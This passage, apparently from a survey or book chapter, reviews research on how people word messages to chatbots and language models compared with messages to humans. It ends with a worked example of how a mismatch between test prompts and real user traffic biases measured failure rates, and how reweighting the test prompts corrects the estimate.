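Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used a measure that subtracts this kind of coincidence. She applied it to conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat, the public collection of users' chats. For any feature t, such as a particular noun, the score is:

Conv(B→A, t) = P(b = 1 | a = 1) − P(b = 1)

Here A writes a message and B replies. The value of a is 1 if A's message contains the feature, and b is 1 if B's reply does. The first term is how often B uses the feature when A has just used it, and the second is how often B uses it overall. A positive score means B uses the feature more often than usual after A does.

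Suppose ChatGPT sends 100 messages, and 20 contain the noun "method". Users write "method" in 10 of their 100 replies, including 5 of the 20 replies to messages that contained it. They therefore used the word 25% of the time after ChatGPT had used it and 10% of the time overall, so their score is .25 − .10 = .15.

Blevins averaged the scores for 100 common nouns, nearly all with at least one synonym, so that the writer had a choice of word. She did the same for nine classes of function words, such as articles and pronouns, which people choose with little thought. For comparison, she used two collections of English conversations between people, one about everyday life and one about problems with the Ubuntu operating system.

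| Who is replying to whom | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| Users to ChatGPT | .141 | .035 |
| People to people, everyday conversation | .132 | .036 |
| People to people, seeking technical help | .104 | .022 |
| ChatGPT to users | .442 | .068 |

By this measure, users aligned with ChatGPT about as much as people align with each other. The main exception was negation, where users scored .081 and people talking to people scored close to zero. ChatGPT aligned with its users far more than they aligned with it. If ChatGPT used a noun in 20% of its replies overall, a score of .442 would mean that it used the noun in about 64% of its replies to messages containing that noun.

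ChatGPT also scored higher than its users in the seven other languages Blevins examined. Across all eight languages, its noun scores ranged from .360 to .590, and users' noun scores ranged from .107 to .144. Her data on conversations between people covered only English, so the finding that users treat ChatGPT much like a person is based only on English.

The noun scores reflect topic as well as style. Someone who asks about an error in their code will get a reply that mentions errors and code, whether or not the model is adapting to that person's vocabulary. ChatGPT's replies are also often long, which gives them more room than a short message to repeat a noun.

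Length distorts the scores for function words in another way. The formula in effect multiplies the share of A's messages that lack the feature by the difference A's use of it makes to B's likelihood of using it. If nearly all of ChatGPT's messages contain an article, users' score for articles must be close to zero, however strongly they respond to the few that don't. Users might therefore align with ChatGPT more than the function-word scores indicate.

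### Changes during a conversation

Blevins found no consistent change in alignment from one turn to the next. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) got a partly different result from 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They tested whether users and the model became more like each other in their language than like the participants in other conversations. The model adapted strongly in its first reply and then levelled off. Users gradually moved closer to the model in their use of personal pronouns, but not in word classes related to the topic.

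The two findings can both be true. Blevins measured how much each message responds to the one before it, and she points out that two writers can grow steadily more alike while the size of each adjustment stays the same. She also found no comparable trend in most other languages, so the change in pronouns may be specific to the conversations Chen and colleagues studied. Their comparison with people is also uncertain. In 500 telephone conversations, speakers became less similar over time by one statistical test, but *Who Accommodates Whom?* reports that a second test fell just short of significance.

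Other research suggests that people and models can converge in meaning without converging in style. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* analysed 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. The two sides converged in meaning in about 77% of cases but diverged in language in about 57%.

### Why the results differ

The picture game measures what people do when they must choose between two names for an object and their partner has just used the name they like less. This seldom happens in open conversation, where a ChatGPT user can change the subject, write "it", or ask for something the model has not mentioned. The 67% and 15% figures therefore can't be compared with Blevins's .141 as if they all measured the same tendency.

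The studies also differ in what they varied. Branigan and colleagues changed only what participants believed about their partner. Lotze and Blevins each compared real machines with real people, so the partner's behaviour changed along with the belief. In Blevins's study, believing that the partner was a machine could therefore have raised alignment with ChatGPT while something else, such as the length of its replies, lowered it.

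Blevins attributes the similar rates to fluency. She thinks that once a model writes coherently enough, people align with it as they do with another person, largely out of unconscious habit. This would also fit Lotze's low counts, because her chatbots often broke the flow of conversation. But fluency can't explain the bench and seat result, because the supposed person and the supposed computer were equally fluent. That gap depended on low expectations, which is why Wu and Cai expect it to weaken with language models.

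A direct test would repeat the picture game with participants who believe their partner is a current language model. Until someone runs that test, the 67% is best read as evidence about how people in 2004 imagined computers.

High expectations of a partner, as well as low ones, may lead people to adopt the partner's words. Wu and Cai cite a study in which language learners aligned more with native speakers than with other learners, possibly because they treated the native speakers as models of correct usage. People who think a language model writes better than they do could copy it for the same reason, and this motive would grow stronger as models improve.

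### Models' copying and test prompts

Other models besides ChatGPT also copy their conversation partners. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models from the Gemma and Llama families take over one side of existing dialogues, and compared each reply with the one the person had originally given. They tested each model on everyday conversations, film scripts and radio interviews, for a total of 48 combinations. In 79% of these, the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the person had, and in 63% they matched the length of the previous turn more closely.

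Models trained to follow instructions generally copied less than models without this training, although they were more likely to repeat names. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) found that models also adapt their grammar when they talk to each other.

Models don't copy everything, however. In the communication game from *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, people and GPT-5 took turns describing abstract figures. People suggested short labels for what a figure resembled, such as "the ice skater", but GPT-5 often listed geometric shapes instead of using them. By the last round, pairs of people shared 43% of their words between successive descriptions of the same figure, while mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 shared 30%. When the researchers told the model to use short analogies, its descriptions became as brief as people's, but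 mixed pairs still shared fewer words than pairs of people.

Even so, the copying is strong enough to affect tests, because some of the wording in the reply being scored comes from the prompt. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model explains medical matters in plain language, and asks it about "contraindications for ibuprofen in patients with hypertension". Many users would type "can i take ibuprofen with high blood pressure". The reply to the developer's version will probably keep "contraindications" and "hypertension", and the model will then get a worse readability score because of words the developer supplied. In a test of whether the model knows the correct medical terms, it would instead get credit for terms that were already in the prompt.

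This can happen even in a test with a single question and answer, since Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o adapted most strongly in its first reply. A developer can check for it by asking for the same information in both wordings and comparing the scores.

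## Politeness, rudeness and candour towards machines

People choose their words to avoid giving offence or looking foolish, as well as to be understood. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people are polite even to computers, which don't take offence. In their view, people respond to social cues such as language without thinking about where the cues come from, so they follow the same social rules with machines as with other people. Researchers call this view "computers are social actors".

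Several experiments from the 1990s support the idea that people apply social rules to computers. According to Branigan and colleagues, Fogg and Nass (1997) found that people did more and better work for a computer that had helped them with an earlier task. In another experiment, people rated a computer more highly when they had to rely on it as a teammate.

### Criticising a computer to its face

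Reeves and Nass illustrate their view with the example of a writer who telephones to ask how you liked their book. You will probably say it was fine, but you might be less kind if somebody else asked. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people are equally tactful with computers.

In one experiment, a computer taught participants some material, tested them on it, and gave a favourable account of its own performance. Participants then rated how well the computer had done. A third answered on the same computer, a third on an identical computer across the room, and a third on paper. Thirty people used a version with written text, and another thirty used one where the computer spoke. In both versions, those who answered on the same computer rated it more highly than the other two groups did, and their ratings varied less.

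All three groups answered questions from the same researchers, so a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain the difference. Participants in this line of research insisted they were not being polite to a computer. But each group had only about ten people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The experiment also had no human tutor for comparison. It indicates that people are kinder about a computer when they give their opinion to that computer than when they give it elsewhere, but they could still be much more polite to a person.

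### Fewer compliments and fewer quarrels

In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) directly compared how people behave towards a supposed computer and a supposed person. They asked 130 students to imagine that a plane crash had stranded them in the desert, rank twelve salvaged items by usefulness, and discuss the ranking with a partner in writing. Some students thought their partner was a program, and others thought it was a student in the next room. Both groups received replies from the same script.

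Students wrote an average of 34.9 words per comment to the supposed person and 27.9 to the supposed program. The difference was much larger for remarks about the relationship between the partners, such as compliments, advice, personal admissions and sarcasm. Students made an average of 11.9 of these to the supposed person and 2.8 to the supposed program. Two readers who did not know whether students had been told their partner was a person or a program guessed correctly from 78.7% of the transcripts.

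Low expectations of the computer don't explain this well, because students rated both partners equally expert at the task. They apparently saw less reason to build a relationship with a program.

Students were also less hostile to a partner they thought was a program. The script had a deferential version and a bossy one, which included orders such as "Put it higher." Students who had described themselves as assertive made nearly three hostile remarks, on average, to a bossy partner they thought was human. The average was below one in most other conditions. Other assertive students stayed calm when the same orders seemed to come from a program.

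### Insults in real conversations

People insult real chatbots. Hill, Ford and Farreras found more profanity in messages to Cleverbot than in messages between people, and Lotze found vulgar language in the logs of German help-desk chatbots. She counted it together with bare commands, abrupt exits and playful questions meant to test the program. Her combined count of 1.5 to 6 instances per conversation is not a rate of rudeness, since a playful question need not be rude and a bare command may just be the normal way to operate a device.

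The hostility in the laboratory probably had different causes from the hostility in the logs. The students were reacting to someone who ordered them about. Users of a help-desk chatbot may swear because it has failed to help them, or to see how it will respond, and they risk nothing by doing so.

People may also behave better when researchers are watching. In an experiment by Lotze's group, participants often gave Amazon's Alexa bare commands, although one said "bitte" (please) when asking for Leonardo DiCaprio's age. No participant swore, which Lotze attributes to the experimental setting.

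Surveys have a different weakness. If people can be polite to a computer while sincerely denying it, they may also badly misjudge how often they type "please" or "thank you" to a chatbot. Measuring the actual rate requires logs, and a rate from a help desk may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

### Lotze's model

Lotze thinks that people both carry over human manners and drop them, depending on the circumstances. Her model places each message on three scales:

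- **The system's human likeness.** This includes its appearance and voice, but Lotze gives particular weight to whether it can sustain a coherent conversation.
- **The user's awareness.** At one end people act on automatic habits, and at the other they choose their words deliberately.
- **The user's language.** This runs from repeating the system's words and returning its greetings, through passively going along with its suggestions, to bare keywords and abuse.

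The same user can move along these scales during a conversation. People tend to keep their habits from human conversation until the exchange breaks down. Then they have to consider that they are dealing with a machine, and they change their approach. In extreme cases, a polite and cooperative user starts insulting the system and leaves without saying goodbye.

Lotze's group has seen the reverse with ChatGPT. Some users started with isolated keywords and wrote fuller requests once they realised it could handle them. Others replied to its suggestions with just "yes", "ok" or "next", as if pressing the enter key. Lotze traces these short replies to older chatbots that led users through a fixed sequence of steps.

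The model can explain why the same person greets a chatbot and later abuses it. But it is hard to test, because logs don't record a user's awareness. Researchers have to infer it from the user's language, which is what the model is supposed to explain.

If breakdowns cause much of the rudeness, people should be more polite to language models, which break down less often. They may be, but *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) found that users were still less polite to chatbots based on language models than to human staff.

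### When a person might be reading

People may write more carefully to humans because they care what humans think of them. In a mock job interview by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), participants deferred more to the interviewer, and tried harder to engage or appease it, when they believed it was human than when they believed it was a computer. Psychologists call such efforts impression management.

Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, studied how people address a chatbot when they know that a person may also be reading. Their two-week experiment in February 2019 involved 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company. The company's website had a chat service that introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". When the program had low confidence in its interpretation of a message, it passed the message to an employee, who replied through the same chat window.

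The researchers randomly varied whether and when customers learned about these employees. Some customers read at the start that, if Lisa didn't know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message". Others were told only when a colleague stepped in, some were told both times, and some were never told.

| What customers learned | Words per message, real customers | Words per message, online experiment |
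|---|---|---|
| Nothing about employees | 7.12 | 7.11 |
| An employee might read the chat | 8.75 | 9.02 |
| An employee was stepping in | 7.21 | 10.61 |
| Both | 8.90 | 12.26 |

Customers who read the notice at the start wrote messages about 23% longer than those who were told nothing. They also used more complex language and a larger share of function words, which people tend to leave out when they type keywords. On its own, the notice that an employee was stepping in barely changed the average message length, although Gnewuch and colleagues found a small effect on writing style overall. More than a third of the customers assigned to receive this notice never saw it, because the program handled their whole chat.

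The notice at the start might have worked by suggesting that the program was not very capable. To check this, the researchers ran a follow-up experiment with 410 people, in which some notices said only that a colleague would read the message if necessary. The wording made no significant difference.

The second column comes from a separate online experiment, in which 288 people asked about an unexpectedly high phone bill. A program wrote all the replies, so no real employee's behaviour could affect the results. Participants who were told about employees still thought they were mainly dealing with a chatbot, but they reported more concern about the impression they were making. On a seven-point scale, this concern averaged 2.74 among those told nothing and between 3.51 and 3.66 in the other groups.

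In a statistical analysis, this concern accounted for much of the effect of the notice at the start. But participants were asked about it after the chat, so writing carefully may have led some of them to report more concern. The evidence that a possible human reader changes people's writing is stronger than the evidence about why.

The extra care made the chatbot less useful, because it recognised short requests more easily than natural sentences and so passed more of the longer messages to employees. The notice at the start also made customers' tone slightly more negative, so people who write in fuller sentences are not necessarily being nicer.

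Test writers may be in a similar position to these customers. People who write prompts for a living know that colleagues will read their prompts, while people using a chatbot at home may assume that nobody will read their messages. If test writers also care about how they come across, their prompts could be longer and tidier than real messages, even though both groups know they are addressing a machine.

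### Telling a machine more

People who worry less about how they come across may also be more candid. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested this in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), using a health interview conducted by a virtual human, an animated character on a screen. They told some participants that software controlled the character, and others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. In both groups, a person actually controlled the character in some interviews and software controlled it in others.

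Participants who believed that software controlled the character reported less fear of disclosing personal information and less impression management. Who really controlled it affected only their ratings of how easy the system was to use. The results come from 154 of the 239 people recruited. The researchers excluded several groups, including everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character, so the results apply to people who accepted what they were told.

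These measures concern how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed. But Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that the team also found that people who believed they were speaking only to a computer disclosed more honestly and openly. The researchers attributed this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging".

If that is right, people can be equally candid without a machine. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent seals a written answer in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will read it later. By the same reasoning, chatbot users might hold back if they thought the company's staff were reading their messages in real time.

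Not every comparison finds that people open up more to machines. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) describes three laboratory experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants. Each participant answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a Google smart speaker; the two machines followed a script. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that comparisons of these three kinds of listener found no significant difference in the themes people talked about. However, the questions largely determined the themes, and people can discuss the same theme, such as their health, with very different degrees of frankness.

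The same paper also cites research in which people disclosed more to empathetic agents based on language models than to purely factual ones. A warm reply might therefore draw out personal details that a user would not have put in a first message, and single-question tests would miss them.

*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) analysed a large 2025 survey and found that people who saw generative AI as non-human tended to confide in it more deeply, especially if they also perceived a "structural similarity" in its responses. This fits the idea that people confide in a machine partly because it isn't a person. But the survey can't establish causation, and confiding a lot may change how people see the AI.

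In an experiment with 286 people, participants feared judgement less from a chatbot than from a human but trusted the human more. They rated their own disclosures as equally intimate with both. Only their sense of anonymity directly affected intimacy.

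## How people write to language models

Most experiments on how people address machines used systems that handled language poorly. Zhang and Yu of Amazon studied chatbots that run on language models and can follow almost anything a customer is likely to type. They compared customers' messages to these chatbots with those to human staff. Both sets came from the stage of the conversation when the chatbot or employee is working out what the customer wants.

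Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Customers' messages to staff scored 5.3% higher than messages to chatbots for grammar, 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The two sets of messages did not differ significantly in how much information they gave, how clearly they stated the request or how strongly they expressed emotion.

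The differences are modest. If messages to the chatbots averaged 3 for politeness, messages to staff would average about 3.4. The vocabulary result could easily be chance, since six comparisons have roughly a one in five chance of producing at least one difference that large by luck. Zhang and Yu also describe messages to chatbots as shorter, but none of their six scores measures length.

The scores are somewhat uncertain because they depend on how Claude rates grammar and politeness, and Zhang and Yu report no check against human raters. The politeness score also mixes courtesy with formality, so a friendly but casual message could score lower. The messages come from one company, which keeps them private, so nobody outside it can score them again.

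Also, no one assigned customers to staff or chatbots at random. Customers who reached a person may have had a more delicate problem or may have disliked chatbots. The telecommunications experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues did use random assignment, and customers wrote more fully when they knew that an employee might read the chat. Customers' beliefs about who would read their messages therefore probably explain part of the gap that Zhang and Yu found, but we can't tell how much from their data.

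### Why imitating terse messages did not help

Companies often train customer-service chatbots on old chats between customers and staff. Zhang and Yu tested whether the difference in style makes such a chatbot perform worse, and whether training on rewritten messages would help. They fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, to read a customer's first message and pick the customer's intent from a fixed list. They trained it on about 13,000 first messages to staff and tested it on 1,357 messages that customers had sent to chatbots.

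They then had Claude rewrite the training messages in two styles, terse and elaborate. In their example, a request for help with a trip to Paris, the original opens with a greeting and ends, "Can you help me find good flight and hotel options?" The terse version is "paris next month. flights hotels?" The elaborate one opens with "Good afternoon!", includes the phrase "the best deals on both flights and accommodations" and closes with thanks.

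Training only on terse rewrites made the model 2.6% less accurate than training on the original messages. Training only on elaborate rewrites lowered accuracy by 1.8%, and training on all three sets together raised it by 2.9%. Zhang and Yu also left the model unchanged and had Claude rewrite customers' messages at the time of use to resemble messages to staff, which lowered accuracy by 1.9%.

Training on terse messages made the model worse at reading terse customers. One reason may be that the rewrites exaggerated how people write to chatbots. Real messages to chatbots scored about 5% lower for grammar and about 1% lower for vocabulary than messages to staff, while the terse rewrites scored 15.8% lower for grammar and 12.8% lower for vocabulary. The rewrites also made every customer terse, whereas some real customers type two keywords and others write a paragraph.

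Rewriting can also remove or change the words that show what someone wants. In the Paris example, "flights hotels?" leaves out the customer's request for help finding options, and the elaborate version changes "good" options to the "best deals", which suggests a customer who cares mainly about price. Claude had instructions to preserve the meaning in both cases. Rewriting messages at the time of use carries the same risk.

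Zhang and Yu attribute the gain to variety in the training data. The mixed set was not closer to real chatbot messages on average, since its grammar score was 35.3% above that of the original messages to staff. (An equal mix of the three sets would have scored only about 14% above, so either the elaborate rewrites dominated the mixture or the published figures contain an error.) But the mixed set contained more examples than any of the others. Without a comparison set of the same size in a single style, nobody can separate the effect of variety from that of the additional examples.

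All of these effects are small. If the original model got 80% of the test messages right, a 2.6% drop would be about 28 messages. The experiment is a useful warning to anyone who plans to have a model shorten test prompts to make them realistic, but it can't show how much harm the mismatch does in general.

### Short messages and pasted text

Larger collections of conversations give a better idea of what people type, though few include messages to humans for comparison. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, the median user message was 13 tokens long, or about ten English words (a token is a word or part of one). A typical reply from the models was 561 tokens long.

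Average message lengths are much higher. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had made public through the share buttons of five chatbot services. Users' messages averaged 135 tokens, but their lengths varied enormously. Someone who pastes in a contract or a long program can contribute as many words as hundreds of people asking short questions, so the average is a poor guide to the length of a typical message.

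How people write also depends on the service. Messages to Perplexity, which works like a search engine, averaged 33 tokens, compared with 142 for ChatGPT and 185 for Google's Gemini. About 63% of requests to Perplexity were for information, compared with 34% for ChatGPT. These users all knew they were writing to a machine, so the difference must come from what they wanted and what kind of product they thought they were using.

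Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Show or Tell?*, divided 211,000 requests from WildChat into parts so they could study wording separately from pasted material. The parts were the task, any background text, any role the user gave the model, and the remaining words used to make the request, such as "please" or "I need". The language of these requests differed significantly from that of similar requests between people. In a later study with the same data, the team noted that users gave the model a role, such as teacher, in fewer than 10% of conversations.

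In *MonitrLLM* (2026), users sent a follow-up message in 61.5% of conversations. The rate was 80% for coding and 30.8% for brainstorming. Participants reported a failure in 30% of the conversations with follow-ups and in 12% of those without. Some people presumably kept writing because the first answer was bad, though a longer conversation also gives the model more chances to fail.

*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that after their first message, users wrote shorter, simpler messages and addressed the model as "you" more often. The researchers think people put more effort into their opening request and then relax. In *ThoughtTrace*, however, message length stayed roughly the same from turn to turn, so the shortening may depend on the users or their tasks.

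Follow-ups also leave more unsaid. For example, "Try again" makes sense only after an earlier message. A test made up of single, self-contained questions therefore leaves out a large part of what people write, even if its questions are natural.

### Newcomers, habits and experience

People may change how they write as they get used to language models. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English messages to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from the ShareChat collection. Models labelled the messages, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. The table gives shares of all messages that asked for information or for a task.

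| Feature of the message | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness marker, such as "please" or a greeting | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| Command, such as "Translate the song" | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Question seeking information | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Task put as a question, such as "Can you translate this?" | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Fragment, such as "Essay about spring" | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted material with no instruction | 3.9% | 7.6% |

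The largest change was that people named the action they wanted less often. They did so in 62.9% of task requests in 2023 and 48.0% in 2025. Part of the fall came from a growing share of follow-up messages, but among opening messages alone the figure still fell from 67.6% to 55.4%. Šekrst and Karlić think people have learned that ChatGPT can work out what they mean. Someone who pastes in an error message now expects an explanation or a fix without asking.

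The comparison can't show that anyone learned to write this way, because it doesn't follow the same people over time. ChatGPT gained many users between 2023 and 2025, and the newcomers may have written this way from the start. People also choose which conversations to share. Šekrst and Karlić call the writers non-professional, but the collection doesn't record their expertise. In a preliminary sample from online communities that discuss prompt writing, the trends were reversed, which fits the usual advice to give models long, explicit instructions.

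Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual users and found that their writing changed little. The data cover about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. People's messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, over their time on the service. Complexity across all Copilot users changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers wrote differently from earlier users. The gap between casual and heavy users was larger still, and heavy users wrote more complex messages from the beginning.

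Copilot users were moving towards longer sentences, and ChatGPT users towards fragments. The two studies measured different things on different services, so they don't contradict each other, but they don't support the idea that all users are gradually settling on one way of writing.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* examined the opening requests of 7,955 WildChat users. Within about five conversations, regular users had each settled into two to four ways of wording their requests, which varied from user to user. They used these for nearly everything, even though they kept bringing new kinds of task, roughly two for every three conversations. They started to experiment again when GPT-4 became available.

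People who wrote "please" in at least one of their first five conversations used it in about 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Early wording may set a pattern, but the gap could also arise because some people are more courteous than others. The researchers tried to adjust for such personal differences statistically, and they acknowledge that their data cannot prove causes.

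Small studies can reveal more about why people change their wording. Lotze saw ChatGPT users move from keywords to fuller requests once they realised it could handle them. Lotze's group had asked the users to plan a trip and write an essay, and has so far described the conversations without counting how many users made this change.

*PAIR* (2026), a two-week study of a conversational agent that offered emotional support, found that people wrote shorter messages as they gained experience with the agent. The number of characters per turn fell by 4.3% a day, which would add up to more than 40% over the two weeks. One participant deliberately cut openings to "use as few words as possible", and another learned to wait for the agent's questions. But a third shared less because the advice had become repetitive. A developer who saw only the message lengths could mistake this person's loss of interest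 for growing skill.

Lotze's users wrote more as they gained experience and those in *PAIR* wrote less, but both groups may have been learning what the system needed. People have reason to include details if they find that a model can use them, or to leave them out if they find that it will ask for whatever is missing. They then seem to keep writing the same way out of habit.

### Coding agents and automated messages

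A coding agent is a language model that can read and change files and run commands. Developers' instructions to such agents differ from ordinary chat because the agent can look up much of what it needs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 messages from developers. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18.2%). Requests to create new code made up 12.1%.

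In about half of all turns, the developers corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it. The most common type of user, which the researchers call an "expert nitpicker", had a stable goal and objected to details. Others made vague requests and left the decisions to the agent. The sample consists of early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, so it may contain a higher share of experts than the wider population of developers.

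*Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which over 80% of human messages had 100 words or fewer and the agents already had written background about the code. A developer who types "fix the login test" may be leaving the explanation to files the agent will read, rather than simplifying their language for a machine.

Sometimes the instructions were first written for people. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 363,624 tasks on the software site GitHub. Developers could write an AI agent a message, mention it in a comment, or assign it an issue, which is an entry in a project's list of bugs and plans. Someone may have written that issue for colleagues months earlier. The agent then receives text addressed to people, even though the developer who assigned the issue knew that a machine would read it.

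Software and other models also write many of the messages that models receive. In *Codified Context*, agents took 16,522 turns on their own, while humans sent 2,801 messages. In 48% of the *SWE-chat* sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent passed at least one task to another agent, so a model wrote the instructions. A developer testing how a model handles all its traffic needs to include these messages, but they don't show how people write.

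Chat collections also contain automated messages. Yan and colleagues calculated an average of 1,993 tokens per user message in a recent version of WildChat, compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The repeated templates that Hicke and Tomlinson found in WildChat probably account for some of the difference, along with pasted documents. A test that treated 1,993 tokens as the length of a normal chat message would be unrealistic.

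### Which older findings still hold

People still write briefly and with few courtesies. Users of the older German chatbots wrote very short messages however long the program's replies were. Of their sentences, 60–70% were incomplete, compared with 40–50% in Lotze's chats between people. Messages in *ThoughtTrace* are also much shorter than the replies, at 13 tokens against 561. Zhang and Yu's politeness gap indicates that customers still don't treat a chatbot like a member of staff, even when its replies are fluent.

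Fischer's point that people vary in how they talk to machines also holds for language models. A simplified style is common, but people don't all use the same register. In Fischer's studies, how people opened a conversation with a machine predicted how they spoke to it later, and a similar pattern appears in the early habits of WildChat's users, on a much larger scale.

Users seem to have largely stopped adapting their language to a machine's limitations. Users of earlier programs added needless detail or changed their grammar to suit the program, whereas ChatGPT's users increasingly leave out even the action they want. Hewitt and Beaver found that customers misspelled fewer words when writing to a simple virtual agent than to staff, while Zhang and Yu found that customers used worse grammar with a language model than with staff. Spelling and grammar are different measures, but the contrast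 is what one would expect if people no longer worry that a typing error will confuse the machine. Blevins found that ChatGPT's users don't borrow its words more than people borrow each other's, although the laboratory experiments with supposed computers had suggested that they would.

People still have to repair conversations, but for a different reason. Users of early systems reworded requests that the program hadn't understood, whereas the developers in *SWE-chat* mostly got a usable response and then objected to what the agent had done. Non-expert users still struggle to understand what a system that runs on a language model can do, as Okada found in a University of Washington thesis based on close analysis of conversations.

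None of these studies of language models randomly assigned users to believe they were writing to a person or a machine. The blunt style could therefore come as much from habits formed with search engines and text messages as from the belief that they are writing to a machine.

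## When a difference in wording makes a measurement wrong

Users' messages to language models are often short, blunt and incomplete, and many test prompts are tidier. A test that uses wording no user would choose can still give the right failure rate if the model fails equally often on users' wording.

### Two averages

A test result is usually an average: developers give a model a set of prompts, count the failures and divide by the number of prompts. Let f(x) be the chance that the model fails on a prompt of kind x, p_test(x) the share of such prompts in the test, and p_use(x) their share of users' prompts. Adding up over all kinds of prompt (the symbol Σ) gives:

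measured rate = Σ p_test(x) f(x)

real rate = Σ p_use(x) f(x)

real rate − measured rate = Σ [p_use(x) − p_test(x)] f(x)

If the test and the traffic contain the same mix of prompts, every bracket in the last line is zero. If the mixes differ but the model fails equally often on all the kinds of prompt whose shares differ, the positive and negative brackets cancel out, because both sets of shares add up to 100%. The measurement can therefore be wrong only if the mixes differ and f depends on what differs. Testers who always write "please" don't distort the measurement if the model fails just as often without it. But models often respond differently to different wordings of the same request, so developers can't assume that wording doesn't affect the failure rate.

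Using the same f in both averages assumes covariate shift, which *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) defines as a change in the mix of inputs but not in the outcomes for a given input. The assumption is safe if x covers everything the model receives, including earlier messages. It is less safe if x is a broad category such as "terse messages", because the terse messages that testers invent may be easier to understand than real ones.

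### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a model with 1,000 prompts, most of them in full sentences, while most users write tersely.

| Kind of prompt | Share of test | Share of traffic | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 20% | 70% | 6% |
| Full sentences | 80% | 30% | 2% |

The failure rate in the test is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.8%, but the real rate is 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 2% = 4.8%. If users send a million messages a day, the developer expects 28,000 failures and gets 48,000.

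With only two kinds of prompt, the error is the gap in shares multiplied by the gap in failure rates. Here that is 0.5 × 4 percentage points, or 2 points. If terse messages failed 3% of the time instead of 6%, the same difference in wording would cause an error of only half a point.

A larger test would not correct this error. With 1,000 prompts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8% to 3.8%, which already excludes the true rate. With 100,000 prompts in the same proportions, the interval would be narrower but still centered near the same wrong estimate.

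The wrong mix of prompts can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a rival model fails on 4% of terse prompts and 3% of full sentences. It would look worse in the test, with a failure rate of 3.2% against the first model's 2.8%, but would do better with real users, at 3.7% against 4.8%.

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues tested how the results of four benchmarks change when the prompts are weighted differently. They point out that counting every prompt equally makes sense only if the prompts are a representative sample of the intended use. Other weightings changed scores by up to 10% and moved models by up to five places in a ranking of 14. The models date from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2. None of the weightings came from real use, so these figures show how much a ranking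 can change but don't measure the error in the published rankings.

### Correcting the mix afterwards

A developer who knows the traffic shares, which requires looking at real messages, can correct the failure rate by weighting the test prompts. Each prompt's weight is its kind's share of traffic divided by that kind's share of the test. A terse prompt counts 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 times and a full sentence 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 times. The test produced 12 failures on 200 terse prompts and 16 on 800 full sentences, so the weighted total is 12 × 3.5 + 16 × 0.375 = 48 failures per 1,000, which matches the true rate of 4.8%.

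This makes the result less precise, because most of the answer now depends on only 200 prompts. *weightflow* (2026), a description of a program for weighting surveys, gives a standard formula for the loss, due to the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example this is 1,000² / 2,562.5, or about 390, so the 1,000 weighted prompts give an estimate about as precise as 390 prompts taken at random from real traffic would. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome (*balance*, 2023). Here the prompts with large weights also fail more often, and a direct calculation gives about 325. The margin of error now runs from roughly 2.5% to 7.1%.

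Developers can accept some error in exchange for precision. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes methods that move the weights closer to one. For example, if the developer used the square roots of 3.5 and 0.375 as weights, the estimate would be 3.7%, still too low, but the effective sample size would rise to about 750.

Reweighting can work well on real tests. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used it to predict four CodeLlama models' scores on coding benchmarks from their results on other benchmarks. They compared the prompts in the two sets statistically and limited extreme weights so that a few unusual prompts could not dominate the result. Their predictions of code correctness were off by 1.1% on average. But coding benchmarks probably resemble each other more than a benchmark resembles everyday chat.

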